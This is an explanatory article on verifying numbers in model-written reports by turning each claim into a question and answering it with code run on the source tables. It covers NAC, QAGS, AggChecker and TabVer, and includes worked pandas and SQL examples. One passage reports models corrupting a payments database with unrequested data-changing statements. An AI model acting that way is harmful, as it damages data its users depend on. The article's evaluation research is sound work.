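# Checking numerical claims in generated text by turning each number into a question and comparing answers

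## What the check does and where it came from

Question-and-answer checking tests whether the numbers in a machine-written text agree with the data behind it. A language model turns a sentence containing a number into a question. Other models answer the question from the original tables, usually by writing code and running it, and a program compares their answer with the number in the text. The more often the two agree, the higher the text scores. The best documented version is the Numerical Accuracy Criterion (NAC), which Zhang, Pan and colleagues introduced in *T2R-bench* (2025), a benchmark of article-length reports that language models write from industrial tables.

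A numerical claim is a statement in the text that gives a value, such as a count, amount, percentage or average. The number in the text is the claimed value, and the tables or documents the text is based on are the source data. Some claimed values are copied from a single table cell, while others are not in the table because the model had to add, divide or average to get them.

Take a company that sells in two regions and keeps this record:

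| Region | Units sold, first quarter | Units sold, second quarter | Returns, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,000 | 1,240 | 12 |
| South | 900 | 950 | 0 |

A language model, asked to describe the second quarter, writes that North sold 1,240 units, that North was up 24%, that South grew 5%, that South had 0 returns, and that the regions together sold 2,160 units. The 1,240 and the 0 are copied correctly from the table. The 24% is calculated correctly, since North added 240 units to a base of 1,000. South added 50 units to a base of 900, which is growth of 5.56%, so 5% is wrong even as a rounded figure. The total is also wrong, because the regions sold 2,190 units, 30 more than the model wrote. All five claims read equally well, and a reader without the table can't tell which two are wrong.

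### How models get the numbers wrong

A model can parse a table correctly and still take a value from the wrong place. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, call such slips data referencing errors. The term covers wrong citations (a value from another row or column, or an invented one) and omissions, where the model skips a row that the task requires. On a standard set of questions about tables, the share of responses with at least one such error ranged from 5.71% for gpt-oss-20b to 46.48% for Llama4-Scout. Qwen3-8B made these errors in 18.45% of its responses when asked to describe a table in words. An explicit instruction not to miscite or omit anything only lowered Qwen3-8B's rate on the question set from 14.04% to 12.50%. These are open models, most of them small, so the rates may not apply to the strongest systems.

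Larger models also make these kinds of error, though. *TABVERSE* (2026), a benchmark of table understanding whose error analysis covers GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, describes answers taken from the right column but the wrong row. It also describes counts and sums that are off by one because the model missed a row or counted it twice, an error found mostly in smaller models.

Time periods are especially easy to confuse, because neighbouring columns often hold the same quantity for different dates. *FrontierFinance* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on building financial models and found projections linked to the wrong time periods, although both systems were good at extracting information from the source documents. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, found that models able to derive a figure correctly on its own would use the adjacent, wrong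 column when they had to fill a table of several measures and periods. Zhang and colleagues also examined a report in which DeepSeek-R1 took the cumulative sales figure for January to May from the table and presented it as Shenzhen's first-quarter sales.

Models also make calculation errors. Sometimes the model does not know which calculation a measure requires. When Tong and colleagues removed the formulas from their prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the table-filling tasks fell from 70.70% to 38.22%, under a strict rule that fails the whole table for one wrong figure. Sometimes the model gets simple addition wrong. Zhang and colleagues print a warehouse report in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct adds one employee's three deliveries, of 16, 62 and 23 pieces, and gets 91 instead of 101. Because of this mistake, the report gives the employee's average delivery as 30.33 pieces instead of 33.67,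 and its overall total is wrong too. Very large tables are another cause of errors, because a table that exceeds the model's input limit gets cut off, and any total or average then covers only the part that was left.

How common these errors are depends on the models and the tables. Lin and Tang (2026) checked 200 sampled reports by hand for *MM-ReportBench*, a later benchmark of reports that combine text and charts, and found invented or wrong numbers in 38.5% of them. The values often looked plausible but were off by a factor of ten or swapped between columns.

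### Why similarity scores miss these errors

For a long time, researchers scored machine-written text mainly by how closely it resembled a reference text written by a human. ROUGE, the usual measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases the two share. If the reference sentence is "North sold 1,240 units in the second quarter" and the model writes 1,420 instead, seven of the eight words still match. As Wang, Cho and Lewis pointed out in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020), such counts give every word sequence the same weight, although a few carry most of the meaning. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) repeats the warning for current practice, noting that a summary with a wrong date or figure may still get a high ROUGE score. Reports are harder still to score this way because they have no single reference, since two competent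 analysts will write quite different reports from the same table.

BERTScore, a more recent measure, compares meanings rather than spellings. To compare two sentences, it represents each word or word fragment as a vector, pairs it with the most similar one in the other sentence, and averages the similarities. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested it on sentences from financial texts, changing only the numbers. A sentence reporting a 2% rise in revenue and the same sentence with 20% received a similarity of 0.97. In another trial, 4% and 40% scored as more alike (0.976) than 3.56% and 4% (0.964). This happens because the method breaks 3.56 into separate pieces and has no representation of the quantity, while 4 and 40 look much alike as strings.

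BERTScore can detect some changes to numbers. When the number in a sentence was changed at random to make several altered copies, BERTScore ranked the copy with the nearest number above the copy with the farthest in 92% of cases. But when the comparison ran across different sentences and the changes followed set rules, such as moving a decimal place, it was right 48% of the time, no better than chance. A score for a report has to work across different sentences. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025) reported a similar problem with answers to questions about tables, where neither BERTScore nor a word-overlap measure could separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

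The check therefore has to compare each number with the data it should have come from. This comparison shows only whether the text agrees with the source data. If a clerk typed 1,240 into the sales table when North had sold 1,204 units, the claim that North sold 1,240 passes. If the model adds a true fact about North from outside the table, the check cannot confirm it. One of the summary datasets used in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) makes a related distinction. It labels errors as intrinsic (the text misstates something in the source), extrinsic (the text adds something the source does not contain) or requiring world knowledge.

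### Questions and answers as a test of summaries

The question-and-answer part of the check comes from work on automatic summaries of news articles. Its principle is simple. If a summary is faithful, a question about its content should get the same answer from the summary as from the article. Kamoi and colleagues set out the procedure that most versions share, for a summary $S$ of a source document $D$:

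1. A program selects spans $a_i$ from the summary, usually names and noun phrases. These are the details to test.
2. A question-writing model produces, with the summary as context, a question $q_i$ to which $a_i$ should be the answer.
3. The answering model $A$ tries the question on the summary itself. If it does not return $a_i$, the question is probably faulty and the program discards it, which also leaves that span untested.
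4. The answering model answers the remaining questions from the source document, giving $A(q_i, D)$.
5. The program measures how similar this answer is to the original span, and averages over the spans.

As a formula, the score of the summary is

$$y_S = \frac{1}{|\mathrm{span}(S)|} \sum_{a_i \in \mathrm{span}(S)} \mathrm{sim}\big(A(q_i, D),\, a_i\big)$$

where $\mathrm{span}(S)$ is the set of selected spans and $\mathrm{sim}$ is any measure of similarity between two answers. For numbers, $a_i$ is the claimed value, $q_i$ is the verification question, and $A(q_i, D)$ is the derived answer, the value that comes out of the source data. In the sales example, the claim about the total leads to the question "How many units did the two regions sell together in the second quarter?" The derived answer is 2,190 and the claimed value is 2,160. If $\mathrm{sim}$ is 1 for equal numbers and 0 otherwise,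 and the answering model makes no mistakes, the five claims score 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the text gets 0.6.

An early and influential form was QAGS, by Wang and colleagues. One of their examples is a rugby report in which Joel Moon scored his first try of the season. The summary gave the try to Kevin Sinfield. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" therefore got one name from the article and another from the summary, and the mismatch also showed which detail was wrong. QAGS took ten names and noun phrases from each summary, generated a hundred candidate questions, kept twenty, and answered each from both texts. It then compared the two answers by the words they shared. (The formula above compares the source's answer with the original span directly, but after the filtering step this comes to nearly the same thing.)

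To test the scores, Wang and colleagues had three people judge each sentence of 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 one-sentence summaries from the XSUM collection. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAGS had a correlation of 54.53 with the human judgments, where 100 is a perfect linear relationship. The best word-overlap measure reached 29.68 and BERTScore 27.63. On XSUM, where the summaries stray further from the article's wording, QAGS reached only 17.49, against 13.22 for the runner-up. Increasing the number of questions per summary from five to fifty raised the CNN and Daily Mail correlation from 41.61 to 57.94. Surprisingly, a stronger answering model did not help. These results are dated, since QAGS used BART to write the questions and BERT to answer them, and both are tiny by present standards. Numbers were also only one of many kinds of detail in the summaries.

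Researchers soon extended the method from articles to data. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), a survey, traces its development from fill-in-the-blank questions in 2019, through QAGS, to a test of table-to-text systems in 2021, and notes that the method depends on good questions and a capable answering model. *Data-QuestEval* (2021) made up for the lack of training material for tables by generating artificial sets of data, question and answer, so that the check needed no human reference text.

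The summary method could not check every number, however. The answering model in QAGS was extractive, meaning it could only copy a stretch of text from the source. That is enough to check the 1,240 units and the 0 returns in the sales example. But it cannot confirm the 24% or correct the 2,160 to 2,190, because neither 24% nor 2,190 appears in any cell and both have to be calculated.

### Claims as database queries

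Database researchers had approached the problem through calculation. *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) presents AggChecker, a tool that, like a spell checker, marks passages of an article that seem inconsistent with its data. The paper defines a claim as a sequence of words stating that a query on a given database returns a particular rounded result. The queries are written in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data, and compute counts, sums, averages, percentages and similar figures over selected rows. To check a claim, AggChecker translates it into a query, runs the query, and compares the result with the number in the text, allowing for rounding. For the sales total, the query adds up the second-quarter units of both regions and returns 2,190, so the claim fails.

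Translating a claim into a query is the hard part. One of AggChecker's test articles, about suspensions in American football, counts four lifetime bans, one of them for gambling. The data doesn't contain the words "lifetime ban" and lists the length of such suspensions as "indef". AggChecker therefore builds many candidate queries from the available functions, columns and values, and ranks them by keywords from the sentence, its neighbours and the headings above it. It also assumes that the claims in one article resemble each other, so easy claims help with difficult ones. Then it runs the promising candidates, often tens of thousands for one article, and raises the probability of any query whose result matches the claimed value. For the gambling claim, the keywords favoured counting all gambling suspensions, which gives 5. Counting only the indefinite ones gives 1, as in the article, and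 AggChecker ended up rating that query as more probable.

Jo and colleagues justify this use of the claimed value by noting that most published claims are correct. That is a reasonable assumption for newspaper articles. But using the claimed value also means that a false number can appear correct when an irrelevant query happens to produce it, and this risk grows as the share of wrong numbers rises.

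On 53 articles with 392 claims, the tool helped uncover errors in about a third of the articles. Working without a human, it caught 70.8% of the false claims, but only 36.2% of the claims it flagged were false, so Jo and colleagues designed it for use with a person who confirms or corrects the query. As a baseline, they also fed each claim to a question generator and passed the questions to NaLIR, a program that translates plain-language questions into database queries. This found 2.4% of the false claims. Even after they extended NaLIR, it could translate only 42.1% of the sentences, and just 13.6% of those translations returned a single number to compare with the text. The 2018 result therefore reflects the weakness of the translation programs of the time more than a flaw in the idea of asking questions. Language models that write code have since taken over the translation. In *From Tables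 to Quantified Statements*, for instance, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) had a model write Python code to test statements with "all", "some", "no" or "most" against a table, and found the verdicts close to those of human annotators.

The Numerical Accuracy Criterion combines the questions of the summary check with the executed queries of the database check. It splits the report into sentences and extracts the clusters of sentences that contain numbers. A language model writes verification questions for each cluster, and three code-writing models each answer them by running Python on the source tables. An answer is kept only if at least two of the three models agree on it. Comparing the remaining answers with the text produces the score. Lin and Tang kept this design for their own benchmark, using SQL queries for the calculations. Unlike AggChecker, the design gives the answering models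 a question that omits the claimed value, so a wrong number in the report cannot bias them towards a query that happens to match it.

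## Finding the numbers and writing the questions

Before a model writes any verification questions, Zhang and colleagues use a program without a language model to find the sentences that need them. The program splits the report into sentences, using the toolkit NLTK for English and Jieba for Chinese. It then searches them with regular expressions, text patterns such as "one or more digits, optionally followed by a decimal point and more digits". Sentences with an integer or a decimal number go into sentence clusters, groups of neighbouring sentences that the later stages treat as one unit.

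Grouping keeps numbers together with the words that explain them. For example, a report on the two sales regions might read, "North sold 1,240 units in the second quarter. That was 24% more than in the first." The second sentence alone doesn't name the region or what it sold, so nobody could write a usable question from it. The cluster also includes the first sentence, which names both. Context can still get lost if it is in a sentence without digits. In "The second quarter was North's best so far. It sold 1,240 units", only the second sentence contains a number, and a cluster with that sentence alone doesn't show what "it" refers to.

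### What digit patterns miss and what they catch by mistake

Many numerical statements contain no digits. A report on the sales table could state that North's sales rose by almost a quarter, that South had no returns, or that North had a dozen. All of these can be checked against the table, but a search for digits would miss them, as it would miss "doubled", "a third" and "twelve". The older checks for news summaries have a similar gap. The methods that Kamoi and colleagues tested select only names and noun phrases, and about 26% of the wrong words in their datasets lay outside these. Roughly a quarter of those missed words were verbs, the class that includes "doubled" and "halved".

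Digit patterns also pick up numbers that are not claims about the data. The sample report that opens the T2R-bench paper describes two Ferraris, the SF90 Stradale and the Monza SP2, with 963 and 789 horsepower, a 0 to 100 km/h time of 2.5 seconds, and a top speed of 340 km/h. A simple pattern finds eight numbers here, but only four are values to check. The 90 and the 2 are part of the cars' names, and the 0 and the 100 only define the acceleration test. The warehouse report with the wrong delivery total contains many dates, and its recommendations are numbered 1, 2 and 3. It also gives a stock change of -41 pieces, which a pattern without a minus sign matches as 41. A pattern that doesn't allow for commas splits 1,240 into 1 and 240. Zhang and colleagues describe their patterns only as matching integers and floating-point numbers, so anyone who rebuilds the check has to decide how to treat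 such cases.

Picking out a number by mistake usually does little harm, because the model that writes the question can ignore it or use it as context. At worst, a sentence whose only number is a date produces an easy question and raises the score a little. But if a number is missed, no question is written about it, and no later stage can recover it. So if one model writes "almost a quarter" where another writes "24%", the first model's claim is not checked, whether or not it is right.

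Lin and Tang give a language model the source tables and the whole report, and it lists the sentences with numerical claims. A language model can recognise "doubled" as a claim about quantity, but it may skip a sentence in a long report, which a pattern search never does.

### How much one question covers

In T2R-bench, a language model receives one cluster and writes a question about all the numerical values in it, "clearly specifying the objects and criteria" from the context. The prompt's single example is a sentence about a car dealership on Kangming Road, with seven sales figures for July 2023, including 20 for the Accord, 123 for the CR-V and 163 for the Fit. The example question lists the seven cars in the same order and asks how many of each the dealership sold in July 2023. It omits the sales figures but keeps the date as context, so it also shows the model how to handle a year that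 the pattern matched.

However, the example is flawed because the Odyssey appears twice, once with 116 units and once with 39. A search of the sales table for "Odyssey" could return one of these figures or their sum, 155, but no single answer can confirm both. Perhaps one of the two names should be a different model. If so, the question repeats the error, and the check will probably count a correct sales figure as wrong.

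Questions about whole clusters can also become very long. One sentence in the warehouse report gives the quantities received and sent out on each of seven days, so one question has to cover fourteen values. Zhang and colleagues limit the answering code's output to ten entries, so fourteen values fit only if the code nests them, for example by date. The comparison then produces one score for the whole cluster.

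Lin and Tang write one question per numerical claim instead. For each claim, their model records the sentence, the claimed value and the verification question. The dealership sentence would produce seven questions, so checking it with three answering models would take 21 queries instead of three programs. However, a failed check would point to a single value.

*TABVER* (Aly and Vlachos, 2024), a paper on fact-checking, links questions to text more precisely. It describes a system that judges whether Wikipedia tables support a claim. A language model writes a numbered list of questions, each paired with the exact words of the claim that it tests. In one example, the question "What is the total population of Ortegal in 2018", about a district in Spain, is paired with the words "larger than 12,000". The answering model finds four municipalities in the table, with 3,945, 1,126, 1,363 and 5,804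 inhabitants, and adds them up to 12,238.

TabVer enforces the pairing through constrained decoding. A language model writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece from a list of candidates with probabilities. While the model writes the tested words, the program removes every candidate that would depart from the claim's wording. Aly and Vlachos added this rule because their model, even after training for the task, sometimes introduced words not in the claim. The model also receives its earlier questions as input when it writes the next one, which makes it less likely to repeat itself or overlook part of the claim. Because the tested words don't have to contain digits, TabVer can ask about "three municipalities", which a digit pattern would miss.

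TabVer gave the right verdict on 70.1% of claims involving numbers. Binder, which translates claims into SQL queries and used the same 7-billion-parameter language model, reached 63.7%. Always guessing the most common verdict would have scored 64.8%. TabVer differs from Binder in several ways, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of TabVer's questions alone. Splitting claims into smaller units doesn't always help. When Aly and Vlachos split the claims into single statements first, Binder's accuracy on the full set rose from 60.9% to 62.7%, but the accuracy of an older program based on handwritten rules fell from 31.6% to 21.8%.

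### What a question has to contain

However much it covers, a verification question needs enough detail to have only one correct answer in the source data. For most tables, this means naming the entity, the period, the unit, any filter on the rows, and the calculation. The sales table has only two rows, but leaving out any one of these already changes the answer:

| Missing detail | Faulty question | What the table gives | Complete question | Answer |
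|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | How many returns were there in the second quarter? | 12 for both regions together | How many returns did South have in the second quarter? | 0 |
| Period | How many units did North sell? | 1,000, 1,240 or 2,240 | How many units did North sell in the second quarter? | 1,240 |
| Unit | How much did North's sales grow from the first quarter to the second? | 240 units or 24% | By what percentage did North's unit sales grow from the first quarter to the second? | 24% |
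| Filter | How many regions sold units in the second quarter? | 2 | How many regions sold more than 1,000 units in the second quarter? | 1 |
| Calculation | What was the regions' average growth from the first quarter to the second? | 14.78% (mean of the two growth rates) or 15.26% (growth of the combined total) | What is the mean of the two regions' percentage growth rates from the first quarter to the second? | 14.78% |

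All the faulty questions are fluent, and a program can answer every one. The check therefore runs without an error but compares the claimed value with the answer to a different question.

The model that writes the questions in T2R-bench receives the cluster but not the table, so it can't detect that "How many units did North sell?" is incomplete when the table covers two quarters. If the report gives the period only in a heading, the question will probably omit it. The instructions mention objects and criteria, and the dealership example includes a month, but neither covers units of measurement or formulas.

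Question writing is a common source of failure in checks of this type. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared many combinations of components for checking summaries and found that the choice of question generator was especially important. *QGEval* (2024) examined 100 machine-written questions about text passages and found faults in 42. Of those, 20 did not match the answer they were written for and 13 were ambiguous. Current models surely write better questions, but a model that isn't given the table cannot add a time period that its input doesn't mention.

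Summary checks filter out bad questions by trying them on the summary first. Kamoi and colleagues found that this step removed about 30% of the names and noun phrases from the check in QAFactEval. It removed fewer than 5% in QuestEval, another method they tested, because QuestEval writes several questions for each detail and at least one usually passes. They counted details that had no passing question as correct, since the methods had found no error in them.

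The same filter would help less with tables. Suppose the sentence is "North sold 1,240 units in the second quarter" and the question is "How many units did North sell?" The question passes because the sentence gives 1,240 as the answer, but the table covers two quarters and the question doesn't specify which one. T2R-bench has no separate filter for questions and relies on agreement among three answering models. It drops a vague question if no two models give the same answer. But if two of them add up both quarters, they agree on 2,240, and the correct 1,240 counts as wrong.

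### Keeping the claimed value out of the question

A question can also reveal the claimed value to the answering model. The answer is then no longer an independent check, because the question shows what result is expected. The clearest example is a yes-or-no question such as "Did the two regions sell 2,160 units together in the second quarter?" A question can also reveal a value from a neighbouring claim. From "North sold 1,240 units, up 24%", a model might write "By what percentage did North's sales rise to reach 1,240 units?" This question hides the 24% but reveals the 1,240, which could also make the calculated growth rate wrong if it were incorrect.

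The answering models in T2R-bench receive a description of the data, the file's location and the question, but not the sentence from the report, so the claimed value can reach them only if the question contains it. The prompt for writing questions does not explicitly forbid including the value, so keeping it out depends on the model following the dealership example. TabVer similarly gives its answering model only the question and the tables.

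Lin and Tang's published prompt is less strict. One model receives the source tables and the full report, and returns the claimed value, the verification question and an SQL query for each claim. The model therefore has the claimed value in its input when it writes the query. Suppose a report states that North sold 1,000 units in the second quarter, but 1,000 is the first-quarter figure. The model can match 1,000 to the first-quarter column, query that column, and confirm the false claim. AggChecker had the same weakness.

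Lin and Tang also describe three models that independently write and run queries. This design is as well protected against wrong numbers as T2R-bench if the models receive only the question. Wrong numbers can pass the check more easily if the models also receive the first model's query, or if the benchmark runs that query.

Showing the tables to the question writer does help it name the right column and period. Replacing the number with a blank ("North sold ___ units in the second quarter") before the model sees the sentence could keep this advantage without the leak.

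### Errors that pass from the text into the question

A question that leaves out the claimed value still takes its other details from the text being checked, and some of these may be wrong. Suppose the sales report contains the sentence "South, the larger region, sold 950 units in the second quarter." The 950 is correct, but North is the larger region. A model might turn this sentence into "How many units did the larger region sell in the second quarter?" The table gives 1,240, so the check marks the correct 950 as wrong. This is an inherited error, because the question identifies South by the text's mistaken description, "the larger region".

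The same question can also cause the check to accept a false number. If the report had stated that South, the larger region, sold 1,240 units, the derived answer would again be 1,240 and the values would match, although South sold 950.

Kamoi and colleagues found this problem in checks of news summaries. In their opening example, a summary reads "For the past 15 years, I have been collecting matchbox labels." The article mentions the matchbox labels, but the 15 years are made up. To test "matchbox labels", the question writer produces "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article describes no 15-year collection, so an accurate answering model marks the question unanswerable, and the check rejects the correct detail. *ErrEval* (2026), which classifies the faults of machine-written questions, lists unnecessary copying from the passage only as a lack of conciseness, but in a factual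 check the copied words can make the result wrong.

To measure how often this happens, Kamoi and colleagues used two collections of summaries in which people had marked each wrong word. CLIFF contains summaries by the models BART and PEGASUS, some of CNN and Daily Mail articles and some of the one-sentence XSum type. GD21 contains XSum summaries by BART. The test sets held 150 summaries of each type from CLIFF and 46 from GD21. A question counted as affected if it copied at least one wrong word. Among summaries with at least one error, the shares of affected questions were as follows:

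| Summaries | QuestEval | QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|
| GD21, XSum | 44.9% | 88.0% |
| CLIFF, CNN and Daily Mail | 26.4% | 45.3% |
| CLIFF, XSum | 48.4% | 99.1% |

QAFactEval has the higher shares because its questions are longer and so more likely to copy a wrong word from the summary. They average 16 to 26 words across the three sets, compared with 12 to 16 for QuestEval.

Inherited errors made the methods reject more correct details, but the size of the effect varied widely. For the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval accepted 92.8% of correct details when the question contained no inherited error, and 65.4% when the question had inherited a detail absent from the article. For the XSum summaries in CLIFF, the rates were 65.4% and 63.8%. In GD21, QAFactEval accepted only 29.3% of correct details even when the question contained no inherited error. Inherited errors therefore caused some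 of the false alarms, but the methods had other serious problems too.

A much simpler method located the errors better. Kamoi and colleagues took the nouns, numbers, adjectives and pronouns from each summary and marked as wrong every one that did not occur in the article. This exact-match baseline needs no questions and no answering model. They compared the methods by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed errors and false alarms, using only details that had passed the question filters:

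| Summaries | Exact match | QuestEval | QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD21, XSum | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| CLIFF, CNN and Daily Mail | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| CLIFF, XSum | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Exact match's advantage was statistically significant in every comparison except with QAFactEval on GD21. The question-based methods did much better at judging whole summaries, and on GD21 they beat the exact-match baseline. This is possible because an error can be copied into a question only if the summary already contains one. If that question then raises a false alarm about a correct detail, the verdict that the summary contains an error is still right.

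### Why shorter questions do not solve the problem

A question with fewer details can copy fewer errors from the summary, but it may be too vague to identify what it is about. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of a summary about floods in Cambridgeshire. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" is clear from the summary, which mentions only one place, but the article also reports bad weather in Norfolk and Lincolnshire, so an answering model may name those instead. "Where has heavy rain caused flash flooding?" leads to Cambridgeshire. The longer "Where has heavy rain caused flash flooding in the early hours of Friday?" has no answer, because the time does not come from the article.

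They then tested whether people could write better questions. For 120 XSum summaries from CLIFF, they wrote more than 1,400 questions in short, intermediate and long versions, and used them in place of QAFactEval's. The share of questions with an inherited error rose from 25.4% for the short version to 48.6% for the intermediate and 67.1% for the long one. It was 72.8% for QAFactEval's questions, which were the longest. Yet the human-written questions did not locate errors better than the automatic ones at any of the three lengths.

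Human questions were clearly better only when Kamoi and colleagues picked the question that gave the best result for each detail, which they could do only because they already knew which details were wrong. So most details do have a suitable question, but they found no rule for choosing it in advance. The trial is limited because the researchers wrote the questions themselves and often built their longest ones on QAFactEval's. It is still good evidence that better question writing alone would not have made those methods reliable at locating errors.

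The underlying problem applies equally to reports on tables and to today's models, because a question writer with no other source of information can identify a question's subject only from the words of the sentence. Kamoi and colleagues distinguish inherited errors from mistakes that the question writer adds, and expect stronger models to remove only the added ones. Their percentages may not carry over, because they come from old summary models and from XSum summaries that were often wrong. Current models make fewer mistakes for a question to inherit, although Lin and Tang still found invented or wrong numbers in more than a third of the reports they examined.

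Exact matching works less well for reports, because many of the correct numbers in them are calculated. Among the five claims about the sales table, a search for matching cells would find the 1,240 and the 0. It would reject the false 5% and the false total of 2,160, but also the correct 24%. It would also accept the claim that North sold 950 units, because 950 appears in the table.

Inherited errors also affect a numerical score differently from a verdict on a summary. If a report invents an online shop for South and attributes the 950 units to it, the question will be about a shop that isn't in the table. QAFactEval would count the unanswerable question against the text. In T2R-bench, the code may fail or the models may disagree, which leaves the claim unresolved and excludes it from the score. If the models agree on a wrong answer, the damage is greater than in a yes-or-no verdict because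 the score is an average, and one false description repeated in ten questions can make ten correct numbers count as wrong.

Tables make it easier to choose the right length for a question. In a news article, it is hard to know which details a question needs. In the sales table, the region, quarter and column heading are enough to identify any cell, so a question writer who knows the headings can leave out the rest of the sentence. None of the three designs quite provides for this, since T2R-bench and TabVer do not show the question writer the table, while Lin and Tang show it together with the claimed values. A question built from the headings would be "How many units did South sell in the second quarter?" The answer is 950, so the correct number passes, but the false description of South as the larger region goes unchecked, as does any other claim that contains no number.

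## Answering the questions by running code on the source data

A language model could answer a question about the small sales table by reading the table in its prompt. Many real tables are too large for this. In T2R-bench, 38 of the 457 tables have more than 50,000 cells, and these average almost 12 million. Models also make mistakes with tables that do fit. In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) gave models a Python tool instead of the table, because language models are unreliable even at looking up a cell or retrieving a row. Showing a model more rows can also lower its accuracy. In *Data Analysis in the Wild*, Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write code to answer questions about government data. It solved 30.8% of the question sets after seeing the first ten rows of each table, and 27.5% after seeing up to 200.

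A model that answers by reading the data also has to do the arithmetic itself, so it could repeat the original addition mistake when checking the delivery total in the warehouse report. If the model writes a program instead, it only has to choose the rows, the columns and the calculation, and the computer does the arithmetic. A person can also read the program to find out why the derived answer differs from the claimed value.

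On small tables, the advantage of running code over reading the table depends on the model. In *CRAFT*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared methods on WikiTQ, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia tables. Qwen2.5-72B answered 57.3% correctly by reading the table and 65.5% by writing programs with Binder. GPT-5-mini reached 85.2% by reading and 84.2% with Binder.

### From a question to a program

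Take the question "By what percentage did South's unit sales grow from the first quarter to the second?" The claimed value is 5%. Suppose the sales table is in a file called `sales.csv`, with the columns `region`, `units_q1`, `units_q2` and `returns_q2`. An answering model could write this short program with pandas, a Python library for working with tables:

```python
import pandas as pd

table = pd.read_csv("sales.csv", thousands=",")
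south = table[table["region"] == "South"].iloc[0]
growth = (south["units_q2"] - south["units_q1"]) / south["units_q1"] * 100
answer = {"South unit sales growth (%)": str(round(growth, 2))}
```

The program loads the file, picks the row for South, divides the increase of 50 units by the 900 units of the first quarter, and multiplies by 100. It rounds the result to two decimals and stores it with a label. The derived answer is 5.56%, so the claimed 5% is wrong.

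The setting `thousands=","` matters because North's sales appear in the file as 1,240, with a comma. Without it, pandas loads the whole column as text. Subtracting one text value from another raises an error, but adding "1,240" and "950" produces "1,240950" without one.

The equivalent SQL query is shorter:

```sql
SELECT ROUND(100.0 * (units_q2 - units_q1) / units_q1, 2)
FROM sales
WHERE region = 'South';
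```

The query also returns 5.56, but only because `100.0` has a decimal point. Some database systems, including SQLite and PostgreSQL, drop the remainder when they divide one whole number by another. With `100` instead, the query divides 5,000 by 900 and returns 5, which appears to confirm the false claim.

T2R-bench answers its questions with Python, while Lin and Tang use SQL. Hasegawa and colleagues found Python much more reliable on the 145 questions in their benchmark that have text answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 54.5% correctly with Python and 24.1% with SQL, and GPT-4o answered 30.3% correctly with Python and 14.5% with SQL. The SQL queries had more syntax errors and used the wrong columns more often. The models worked with tables as government offices had published them, whereas SQL is better suited to tidy databases.

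### What the answering models receive

Zhang and colleagues give each answering model the question, the data description and the file path. They also tell it to load the file with pandas, round all calculated results to two decimals, return a dictionary (a list of labelled values) with at most ten keys, and handle errors and different file formats.

Because the program opens the file itself, it works with the complete table even if the model that wrote the report received only part of it. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that its report covered 102 countries. The table has 217, and Zhang and colleagues suspect the table was too long for the model's input. A program that counts the countries would find all 217. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 faulty reports by hand and attributed 25% of the errors to such truncation.

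The answering model, however, writes its program from the description, so it may have to guess how the table spells a name or a date. If the file has "South Region" instead of "South", the program above finds no row. A good description prevents many of these mistakes. Hasegawa and colleagues summarised each column by its type, its share of missing values, and its range or a list of its categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 36.0% of the question sets with this summary, up from 31.0% with the first ten rows.

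The instruction that the code should "strictly match column names mentioned in the user's query" fits badly with the rest of the design, because the model that wrote the question was not given the table. A question about "units sold" may concern a column called "outbound quantity", in which case the question contains no column name to match.

Rounding to two decimals gives the three programs' answers a common format but makes small numbers less precise. If a program expresses South's growth as a fraction, 0.0556 becomes 0.06, or 6% instead of the correct 5.56%.

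The limit of ten keys stops a program from returning a whole column when the question asks for a few values. Models may still label the same value differently, such as "South growth" and "growth_rate_south". An ordinary program can't easily match these labels, which is one reason a language model compares the answers later.

Code written by a language model can also damage the data it runs on. Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, tested models on a payments database. Models working without declared rules submitted 166 statements that would have changed the data, and they corrupted the database twice. A check should run on a copy or with read-only access, because otherwise the code for one question could change the data used to answer all later ones.

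### Why a program can run and still be wrong

A program that crashes does little harm, since the check discards its answer. Most wrong answers come from programs that run normally. *AptMQL-Bench* (2026) tested queries for MongoDB, a database system with its own query language. About 98.5% of the queries written by Claude models ran, but Claude Opus 4.5 got the right result for only 57.38% of the questions, or 70.34% when it also received background knowledge about the data.

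Hasegawa and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash by cause. In the largest group, 32.4%, the code left out a filter that the table required but the question did not state. For example, a population table may have rows for men, women and the total, so adding up all the rows counts everyone twice. Another 23.2% came from failed conversions, such as dates with the day and month swapped or numbers left as text.

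Ambiguous column names cause errors that are harder to notice. A table may have one column for the calendar year and another for the fiscal year, and a question about "2023" fits both. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) describes a case in BIRD, a widely used set of questions about databases. The question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the official query, written by a person, uses a column named "Enrollment (K-12)", which also includes kindergarten.

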